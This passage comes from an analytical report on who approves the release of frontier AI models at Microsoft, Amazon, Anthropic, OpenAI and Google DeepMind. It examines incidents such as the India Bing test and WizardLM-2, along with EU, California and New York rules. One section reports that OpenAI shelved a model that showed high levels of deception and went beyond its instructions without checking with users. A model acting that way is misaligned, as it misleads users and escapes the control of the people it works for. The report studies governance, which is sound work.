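The board was created specifically to review powerful models, and its procedures were about four years old when Microsoft published its framework. Microsoft could have given the board the final decision on the MAI models too, but the framework gives that decision to the Executive Officers.

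### The India test

In a June 2024 New York Times story, which the NZ Herald also carried, former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo alleged that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

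Kokotajlo heard this from colleagues. He had been willing to give up about $1.7 million in OpenAI shares rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which is good evidence that he was sincere but not that his colleagues had told him the truth.

Later accounts support him. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described the test in a book about OpenAI. According to Business Today's report on the book, *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025), it was the first deployment of GPT-4 outside OpenAI's controlled environment, and OpenAI's independent directors found out informally. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the safety board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.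 These accounts aren't fully independent, since they seem to rely heavily on people from OpenAI.

Microsoft's account changed over time. The company first explained itself in February 2023, after the Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India had complained of disturbing replies in November 2022. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This did not rule out a switch to GPT-4 by 2022.

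In June 2024 another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. The reference to a predecessor is puzzling, because Microsoft had told the British government that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. Perhaps the board had changed its name or membership but kept its procedures.

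Microsoft later confirmed, after a magazine investigation, that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. If so, Shaw's denial was wrong. The report is second-hand, but it fits what Hagey and Campbell said.

The process failed at the decision to release. Under the rule Microsoft described in 2023, putting GPT-4 into Bing looks like a "downstream deployment" that needed review first, even if only some users in one country received it. Microsoft might reply that a small test is a sensible way to find problems before a big launch, and that the rule could have been worded differently in 2022. But the board was meant to look for such problems before any users encountered them.

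It is less clear who should have stopped the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, summarises Hagey as saying that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, allowed Microsoft to go ahead. In a joint arrangement, each company can assume that getting approval is the other's job. Microsoft also controlled Bing, so it could start the test on its own once it had the model.

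OpenAI's advice didn't prevent the wider launch either. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly with GPT-4 in Bing because reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers might take time, but Microsoft went ahead, according to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023). This is compatible with Shaw's statement that a board had approved the early 2023 release, since one part of OpenAI could have urged caution while the board approved the release.

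### Which versions needed the board's approval?

The board's authority over new versions of GPT-4 was also disputed. Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that the board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's account.

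A second disagreement was about the later GPT-4 Turbo. According to thezvi's summary, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model didn't have to go to the joint board. The company's top lawyer denied saying this. Musk's lawyers made a similar claim at the 2026 trial. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert they had hired, testified that directors couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported.

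thezvi thinks that skipping the review of GPT-4 Turbo was "not crazy" in itself, and objects to the alleged lie. That is a reasonable distinction, because a board that had to review every small update would soon have no time for the important ones. But someone has to decide which updates are small. If Hagey's account is right, a chief executive who wanted to release the model could settle the question by citing legal advice that the lawyer denied giving.

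The most visible consequences were at OpenAI. TechCrunch lists the India deployment among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023, although he returned within days. Microsoft's documented changes were to the product. By October 2023 it had limited the number of exchanges in a Bing conversation to stop the chatbot from drifting. Neither company appears to have said whether it changed the board's rules after the India test.

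### WizardLM-2

In mid-April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a family of three language models that anyone could download, and Microsoft removed them within hours. Microsoft's model card, *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024), describes the most advanced of the three as highly competitive with leading proprietary models.

The team apologised on social media. It wrote that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step, because it hadn't released a model for months and was "unfamiliar with the new release process". The team also said it was now completing the test quickly, according to the message reproduced by Android Authority.

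An employee told The Information, in a report quoted by Slashdot, that the Deployment Safety Board had to approve every AI model before Microsoft published it, and that the board tested for harmful abilities such as producing violent or disturbing content. Six months earlier, Microsoft had described a narrower role, in which only models that reached a capability threshold needed the joint board's review. Microsoft may have extended the board's remit to its own research models, or the employee may have meant a separate internal board with the same name.

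Nobody seems to have contested the board's authority in this case. If the employee was right, the rule was clearer than most rules in Microsoft's later framework, since it had an obvious trigger and a single approver. It failed because the researchers could upload the model without the board's approval. A technical lock, such as a publishing account that needed a code from the board, would have stopped the upload even if the researchers had never heard of the new process.

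Someone at Microsoft had the power to reverse the release and did so quickly, but not before several people had downloaded the models. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that copies were spreading online. The harm was probably small, because a missed toxicity test doesn't mean that a model is toxic, let alone that it can help someone build a weapon.

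It isn't clear whether Microsoft changed its release process afterwards. Toxicity isn't among the dangers the Frontier Governance Framework tracks, so a similar slip today could break the company's ordinary rules without involving the framework.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, worked on AI products for retail customers. He thought Microsoft's Copilot Designer, an image generator derived from OpenAI's DALL-E 3, was unsafe. He said it could add harmful content to a picture even when the request was as innocent as "car accident". ABC17 News' *Microsoft employee* reported that his complaint cited sexualised images of women. He also objected to Microsoft marketing the tool as safe for children.

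Jones spent three months trying to get Microsoft to address his concerns, according to an Associated Press story in the Durango Herald. He repeatedly urged the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and he says it refused. He also alleged that Microsoft's lawyers blocked his attempts to warn the public about DALL-E 3, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

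In February 2024 he met US Senate staff. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board of directors. In his letter to the directors, he argued that Microsoft should disclose known risks without waiting for regulation. He contrasted the company with Google, which had recently suspended its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people after complaints. Fortune (2024) reported that the commission confirmed receiving his letter but wouldn't comment further.

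Microsoft replied that it had "robust internal reporting channels" for investigating and fixing such problems. But Jones had already raised his concerns inside the company, and his main complaint was about the response he got.

Jones disputed whether the safeguards were good enough and whether a product that customers were already using should stay available. Microsoft wasn't obliged to agree with him, since a large company can't give a veto to every employee who thinks a product should come down. It could reasonably have decided to improve the filters and leave the tool available. The public accounts are less clear about who made the decision, whether that person was independent of the product team, and who would hear an appeal. Jones ended up appealing to the directors, who oversee the whole company and aren't well placed to judge individual prompts.

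In its framework, published eleven months later, Microsoft promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Those protections can help an engineer who is afraid to speak up, but they wouldn't have settled this dispute, because Jones had complained under his own name and the people he complained to had turned him down.

### Amazon's employee letter

There is much less public evidence about disputes at Amazon, and the best-documented episode isn't about a model release. This doesn't mean that Amazon handles such disputes better. Microsoft's disputes became public because former employees of its partner talked, researchers made their mistake on a public website, and one engineer was willing to write to regulators under his own name. Those reasons had little to do with the quality of Microsoft's governance. A disagreement among Amazon's testers, security staff and executives could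 easily have stayed private.

In late November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the senior leadership team. They warned that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, to our jobs, and to the earth" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI*). Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, an internal campaign group, published the letter.

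The signatories wanted a detailed plan from Amazon for powering every data centre with renewable energy, and a commitment that its AI wouldn't support violence, surveillance or human rights violations. They also asked for "ethical AI working groups" that would give employees a voice in how the company used AI in different jobs, according to LeadDev's *Amazon employees demand a voice in AI decisions amid layoff fears* (2025).

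The letter therefore contested who sets Amazon's rules for AI, not who approves a particular model. The working groups might have had a say in whether warehouse managers could use AI to schedule shifts, but it isn't clear they would have had a role in deciding whether a Nova model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Under the framework Amazon had published nine months earlier, that decision remained with the testers and senior leadership.

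The employees who signed ranged from IT staff to workers at Whole Foods, Amazon's supermarket chain. They signed anonymously, so it is hard to know how many had direct knowledge of how Amazon develops its models. The letter is evidence that many employees wanted more influence, but it is weaker evidence that a specific safety decision had gone wrong.

*Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Amazon responded by defending its investments in AI and the climate. It isn't clear whether the company set up any of the working groups.

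## How do other developers and the law assign this decision?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have created posts or committees specifically for the risks of advanced AI. But OpenAI's chief executive still makes the final decision, Anthropic's chief executive shares that decision, and senior managers lead Google DeepMind's councils. Rules in the EU, California and New York push developers to organise responsibility for severe risks, but none requires a company to tell the public who approves its models.

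### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, reviews major contracts and receives reports of violations.

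The officer shares the biggest decision with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and some internal ones. The company's experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it.

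If the officer wants another month of testing and Amodei wants to go ahead, the policy seems to require both to agree, which would give the officer a veto. But Anthropic has not published a rule for breaking a deadlock, and the policy's governance section does not protect the officer from dismissal.

These two people can't decide alone if a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add little danger because competitors' models pose much of the same risk anyway. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors, must then also approve the report. This is a good rule because that argument is a tempting excuse for a company under commercial pressure. Microsoft's raters can also take competitors' models into account, but doing so doesn't send the decision to anyone more senior.

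Anthropic's procedure has a gap because the company doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. It promises a separate published analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the joint approval by the chief executive and the officer applies to the Risk Reports. For a release between reports, outsiders can rely only on the officer's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions.

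The holder of this dedicated post may also have other work. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. A chief scientist understands the models better than most people, but also has a professional interest in their progress. The policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff" and doesn't require them to be independent of the teams that build the models.

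Anthropic is clearer about who could halt development than about when they would have to. Its original policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI explains. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with narrower promises, such as delaying a highly capable model if no competitor is close to building one. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The Future of Life Institute has urged the company to reverse the change. Microsoft has the opposite problem, since it doesn't say who would order a pause.

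Anthropic has the clearest procedure of the five companies for changing its policy. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so unlike Microsoft, it couldn't approve a model under a loosened threshold that the public hadn't yet seen.

Anthropic employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and complaints about the officer must go to at least one director. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and roughly once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures. An engineer in Shane Jones's position would have a formal route to the board, but only for a breach of the policy, so Jones's complaint about an image generator probably wouldn't have qualified.

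### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, separates advice from decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendations. An appendix defines this as the chief executive (Sam Altman) or someone he designates. OpenAI therefore identifies its final approver more clearly than Microsoft or Amazon, but like Microsoft, it allows an unnamed delegate.

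OpenAI's Advisory Group is a dedicated body, but it doesn't have the final say. If it advised against releasing a model, Altman could release it anyway. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove his power to override the group. The group would then be the final approver, but it wouldn't be fully independent, because its members would still work for Altman.

The board's Safety and Security Committee provides a check on Altman's decision. OpenAI (2025) says the committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has publicly given any committee of its own board such a strong power. The committee can use this power only if it hears about the concerns in time. In 2022, before the committee existed, OpenAI's independent directors reportedly learned of the GPT-4 test in India only informally.

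In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California and the EU. It has the same name as Microsoft's framework, and its section on responsibility is mostly about legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee severe risks "for EU purposes".

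A regulator can learn from this which company to pursue, but little about who decides on a release. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Irish directors can block a model in Europe after Altman has approved it in San Francisco. Elsewhere in the document, it says that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved", without saying by whom, and refers readers to the appendix of the older framework for details.

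OpenAI is more specific about who can propose changes to this document, including the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which may or may not include the power to reject them.

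The Preparedness Framework still matters. OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of the company's approach when it published the newer Frontier Governance Framework. In September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model to reach the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, but there was no sign of a published successor by early December.

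### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Jain said it showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

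It isn't publicly known who decided to delay OpenAI's model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and Jain explained the outcome to the press. Formally, Altman or a delegate should have decided, perhaps on the Advisory Group's recommendation, but the news reports don't mention the group or the board's committee. Jain might have made the decision as a delegate, or might only have announced it.

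The decision may also have come from outside the formal procedure. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, while the complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra was that it deceived people and overstepped its instructions. The Frontier Governance Framework covers deception under loss of control, but OpenAI describes most of its risk levels in that area as exploratory. An executive could reasonably have stopped the model before it crossed any threshold.

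The episode is good evidence that internal objections can stop a major release even at an awkward moment, since OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference. It is weaker evidence that a dedicated safety group makes this more likely, because nobody outside the company knows what the group did.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A developer loses customers when it holds back a model, and its competitors may be less careful. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. It would then matter less whether Altman or a committee gave the company's approval, since the government could block the release either way.

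OpenAI has also stopped work at an earlier stage, during training. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, and in September it paused training of its most advanced models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run. This would create a regular point at which someone had to decide whether to continue training.

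### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, it tests models for signs that they are approaching a dangerous capability and prepares a response plan if it finds them. An "appropriate" governance body then reviews and approves the plan. The company gives its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples. If a model has reached a dangerous level, the company will make it generally available only after the appropriate body accepts a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are adequate.

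The AGI Safety Council is Google DeepMind's closest equivalent to a dedicated body for frontier AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led the council, which analysed risks and recommended safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews a much wider range of projects against Google's AI principles. Its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director for responsibility.

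This arrangement combines a specialist committee with bodies whose work covers much more than frontier risk. Naming the possible decision-makers is better than referring only to "senior leadership", but the words "such as" and "and/or" leave it unclear which council decides on a particular model. If the AGI Safety Council rejected a plan and the Trust & Compliance Council accepted it, outsiders couldn't tell which decision would stand. It is also unclear from the framework whether the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could overrule them all.

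### The five companies compared

| Company | Who recommends | Who approves | Is the approver named? | Is the post dedicated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust | Yes, by post | The officer's is |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Yes, except for the delegate | The advisory group is, but not the approver |
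| Google DeepMind | No one named | One or more councils | Three examples, without a rule for choosing | The AGI Safety Council is |
| Microsoft | No one named | Executive Officers or their delegates | No | No |
| Amazon | Testers report results and developers propose safeguards | "Senior leadership" | No | No |

Of the five companies, only Anthropic lists the holder of a dedicated safety post, by title, among its final approvers, and its chief executive has an equal part in the decision. OpenAI's final approver, like Microsoft's and Amazon's, is an existing executive. All five leave the decision to people whose careers depend on the company's success. Microsoft and Amazon therefore differ less from the other three than a count of safety officers would suggest.

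OpenAI also shows that a company can name its approver without creating a new post. Microsoft could do the same by replacing "Executive Officers" with, for example, "the vice chair and president" and keeping the rest of its procedure. Amazon could say whether its head of model development has a vote.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on responsibility. Signing it is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which they must obey whether or not they sign. Amazon and Microsoft have signed, as have Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

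The relevant chapter covers models with systemic risk. Amazon's Ergo is probably near the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, which it would cross after training on about 30 trillion tokens.

Signatories commit to dividing responsibility for severe risks into four functions:

- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks. The Code suggests a committee of the board or another independent council.
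- Ownership means managing the risks day to day. This falls to the executives who run the research or product development that creates them, and to the managers below them.
- Support and monitoring means helping those executives and checking on their work. At least one executive who doesn't run research or product development should be in charge of it.
- Assurance means telling the board, or a similar body, whether the whole process is adequate. Internal auditors would normally do this, with outside help where appropriate.

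In a furniture factory that uses a flammable varnish, the production manager would be responsible for the fire risk. A safety manager with no production targets would monitor it, an auditor would check whether the fire drills had taken place, and the directors would oversee all three.

The Code expects the people who create a risk to manage it, because they know the work and can change it, and relies on the people who oversee them for independence. Critics of the companies often have a different kind of independence in mind. By the Code's standard, Amazon is right to send worrying test results to its head of model development, provided that someone outside the model development organisation checks what happens next.

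Anthropic's arrangement seems to fit the same standard less well. A Responsible Scaling Officer with no other job could monitor the risks, but one who also helps run research is closer to owning them. The company would then need another executive to monitor them.

A signatory that follows the Code's detailed suggestions can presume that it has divided responsibility properly, but it may choose another arrangement. The Code doesn't require a single final approver. It does ask for a healthy "risk culture", in which staff can challenge decisions and the people who assess risks are independent enough to do so honestly. That could help a tester who works in the division that wants to launch a model.

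### How Microsoft and Amazon compare with the Code

| Function | Microsoft's published text | Amazon's published text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board of directors | No one named |
| Ownership | Executive Officers or their delegates | The development team applies safeguards and "senior leadership" approves them |
| Support and monitoring | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework, but no one clearly monitors the owners | The Responsible AI Governance Program can see whether teams follow the framework |
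| Assurance | Independent internal audit | No one named |

Microsoft covers more of the list. Its weakest point is monitoring, which is strange because the Office of Responsible AI could do it. Natasha Crampton, who heads the Office, doesn't run any of the teams that build models. Microsoft could fill the gap by stating in the framework that the Office checks how those teams rate and test their models. The Office may already do this in practice.

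Amazon's text fits the Code well on ownership and partly on monitoring, but it barely covers oversight or assurance. Nemesys and METR reviewed some of the company's test results, but neither checked whether Amazon had followed its own procedures, as an auditor would. Anthropic's annual outside review comes closer to what the Code means by assurance, and OpenAI assigns oversight in the EU to a specific board.

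The gaps don't show that either company has broken its promises under the Code, because the public may be seeing only part of the evidence. Signatories must describe in their frameworks how they allocate responsibility, and they give the EU's AI Office access to the full text with as few redactions as possible. They publish only a summary, and only where doing so would help to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of a fuller document. Microsoft and Amazon may have sent regulators an unpublished list of responsible positions, with a rule for settling disagreements.

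This explanation is more convincing for Amazon, whose public framework is about five months older than the Code. Amazon couldn't have written it to match the four functions, and a later document for the AI Office would probably be more precise. Microsoft revised its framework seven months after the Code and tied its scope to the EU's rules, so it could have named its approvers publicly and chose not to.

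### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires less detail. A developer that meets its thresholds must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, its "internal governance practices" for ensuring that it carries out the rest of the framework. It must also explain how it reviews test results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The law doesn't specify how detailed these descriptions must be, so it might be enough to name the chief executive as the approver, or to write that senior leaders review the evidence.

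GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks such as Anthropic's were a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. That may be one reason California lets each company design its own chain of command. The companies had already built different ones, and legislators had little evidence about which worked best.

Under SB 53, the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which includes a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. If a company writes that its chief security officer can veto any release, and then releases a model over the officer's objection, it has probably broken the law. A company that promised only a review by "senior leadership" could do the same thing with much less legal risk. The law therefore encourages developers to keep their promises, but it also unintentionally encourages them to make those promises vague.

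The law is more specific about what happens after a decision. A developer must publish material changes to its framework within 30 days, with its reasons. Microsoft's new promise to publish revisions within 30 days matches this deadline, as does OpenAI's, so Microsoft's change may be less voluntary than it looked. Large developers must also give the employees responsible for severe risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least every quarter. A tester's warning should therefore reach the board eventually, though it could easily arrive after the launch.

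New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have gone further by requiring developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Those people would not necessarily have been the ones who approve releases, but they would have had to answer for the company's conduct. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

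The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it lets the developer choose the approver. Both laws are aimed at models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Amazon may fall outside them.

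## Does using existing bodies clarify or blur who decides?

Existing bodies can enforce a safety decision because their members already control budgets, staff and launch dates. But using them doesn't automatically make it clear who decides. Microsoft and Amazon had reviewed AI products for years before they wrote their frameworks, yet outsiders still can't identify the person at either company who approves a dangerous model. Defenders of the arrangement can blame vague drafting for this, though critics can respond that relying on existing bodies makes it easy to be vague.

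### The case for existing bodies

A new safety officer would have to hire staff, learn how products reach customers and win over engineers unfamiliar with the role. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI did this years ago. It has rules that product teams must follow, champions in every division and reviewers who handle hundreds of difficult cases a year. Amazon makes a similar point about its responsible-AI "pipeline", the series of checks it carries out while building a model. Its *Building trust into AI* cites more than 70 tools, over 500 research papers and tens of thousands of hours of employee training.

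This part of the case is stronger for Microsoft than for Amazon, because only Microsoft has publicly described a central office that can impose requirements on products. Tools and training help people find problems, but they don't give anyone the authority to delay a launch.

A single programme can also track a risk from a model into the products built on it, which is Microsoft's main reason for integration. Microsoft argues in its framework that checks on models are necessary but not sufficient, because many risks depend on who uses a model, where and for what. Its model developers therefore pass information about performance and responsible use to the teams that build products. More recently, Microsoft has said it must also govern interactions among models, agents, tools, data and people.

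MAI-Cyber-1-Flash looks weak on its own but is part of a system that is very good at finding software flaws. An officer with authority over only the model might have approved it without looking at the system.

Amazon gives less of an argument for integration, citing only the company-wide "visibility" it expects. It also says that frontier risks require specialised evaluation methods and safeguards, which is a reason for separate tests but not necessarily for separate decision-makers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the nuclear, finance and national security sectors all distinguish manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. An organisation can make that distinction and still have the same executives responsible for both.

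The last premise is that senior management is much harder to abolish than a small safety post. Such a post can end up with no budget and no allies, and a chief executive who finds it inconvenient can abolish it.

### OpenAI's disbanded teams

OpenAI's history gives this premise some support. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20%.

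In October 2024 Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI and that the company was also breaking up his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. In February 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its small Mission Alignment team and moved the members to other jobs.

But none of these teams could formally approve or block a release. They did research, gave advice or explained the company's mission. The Safety Advisory Group, which does have a formal role in release decisions, outlasted all three. Anthropic's post of Responsible Scaling Officer has also lasted since 2023, through a change of holder. The OpenAI cases are good evidence that a company can deprive a specialist team of resources or dissolve it, but weak evidence that a dedicated post with decision rights would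 be treated the same way.

Belonging to an older programme does not protect a small team either. Schiffer and Newton (2023), in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, reported that Microsoft had cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people at its largest to about seven in a reorganisation, then laid off the rest. The team had helped designers turn the company's AI principles into product features. Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules and ran the reviews. In both companies, bodies with a place in the formal procedure lasted longer than those without one, regardless of age. These are only a handful of cases, but they suggest that formal powers protect a safety body better than age does.

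### The case against

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon identifies its final approvers, and Microsoft's can delegate to anyone. Using existing bodies doesn't seem to have caused this, since OpenAI's final approver also holds an existing post, and OpenAI names that post.

Giving a duty to an existing body doesn't force a company to be vague about who decides, but it removes one occasion for being precise. To create a new post, a company has to write a title and a list of duties so that people can apply. It can skip that step when it hands the duty to "senior leadership", whose members already have titles and don't need to be recruited.

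Existing executives are responsible for AI's growth as well as its risks. Schiffer and Newton described a recording of a meeting in which John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told the ethics and society team that there was very high pressure from Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Scott helps lead the Responsible AI Council, and Nadella is one of the more likely people meant by the title "Executive Officers". The same problem is worse at Amazon because the head of model development receives the testers' warning.

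Defenders can say that the executive is the right person to hold responsible, because whoever gains from a launch should also bear the consequences of getting it wrong, and only someone with authority over the developers can make them stop. A safety officer with no stake in the product might object too often and soon lose every argument with the people who bring in the revenue. This is a good reply as long as somebody without a stake in the launch checks the executive's work, but such a person is hard to find in either framework.

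Another worry is how closely reviewers would examine frontier models. If Microsoft released two a year, they would make up fewer than one in a thousand of its generative AI cases. Reviewing them would add little work, but reviewers who spend most of the year on questions such as whether a sales assistant needs another warning may come to expect that any problem can be fixed and the product released.

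Research on visual search gives some reason for concern. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The analogy is loose, because reading a test report is very different from scanning a picture.

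Microsoft has a better answer to this objection than to the previous one. Its procedure is supposed to identify frontier models in advance using legal definitions and benchmark scores, so it doesn't depend on a tired reviewer noticing the one case in a thousand that is special. Specialisation also has a drawback, because people who handled only frontier releases might see one or two cases a year and get little practice.

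The final objection is that the older procedures assess how people will use a product, whereas a dangerous ability belongs to a model and stays with it wherever it is used. Microsoft's restructured Responsible AI Standard partly addresses this by setting separate requirements for frontier models. In the 2026 framework, Microsoft also starts from the danger, working with outside experts to map who might cause a disaster, how, and which steps would be hardest for them. If growing a pathogen is the hardest step and the model can't help with it, testers may be able to rule out that scenario early.

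The older procedures also rely on learning from release, as Microsoft did with Copilot Cowork, and this practice is harder to adapt. It is sensible when mistakes are small and reversible, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that extreme harms could be immediate, with too little warning for developers to react. Microsoft can still release a model in phases when it runs on the company's own servers, and lists this among its safeguards. Amazon lost that option when it published Ergo's weights, so nearly all the useful checking of that model had to happen before launch.

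### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies have argued for decades about who should be responsible for a risk and who should check their work. Many use the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors popularised in 2013 and revised in 2020. The first line is the people whose work creates a risk, who manage it day to day. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who set limits, advise the first line and challenge it. The third is internal auditors, who are independent of management and tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. The EU's code of practice divides responsibility in a similar way.

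Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Schuett argues that it could expose risks that no team is covering, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee executives. The first benefit is especially relevant to Microsoft and Amazon, because when many bodies share responsibility for AI safety, each can assume that another is dealing with a problem.

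Under the three-lines model, a company can fill all three lines with existing staff, provided it keeps the jobs separate. On this view, which line a body belongs to matters more than whether the body already existed, and the two companies' arrangements make it hard to tell which line that is.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI looks like a second line, because it writes rules and reviews other teams' products. But the Executive Officers can delegate their approval to anyone, including Natasha Crampton, who leads the Office. If Crampton approved a model as their delegate, the Office would have to oversee its own leader's decision. A more junior delegate from the Office would create the same problem. A delegate from the product group would avoid that problem but would be approving the group's own work.

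Amazon mixes the first and second lines within one small group. The senior vice president for model development belongs to the first line, while the Chief Security Officer and the lawyer would normally belong to the second. If "senior leadership" means these three people, the owner of the risk makes the decision together with the people who should challenge that owner. The Chief Security Officer would then share responsibility for a release they should be free to criticise.

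Dedicated posts can cause the same confusion. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to the first line or the second, because the officer both approves decisions and oversees the policy.

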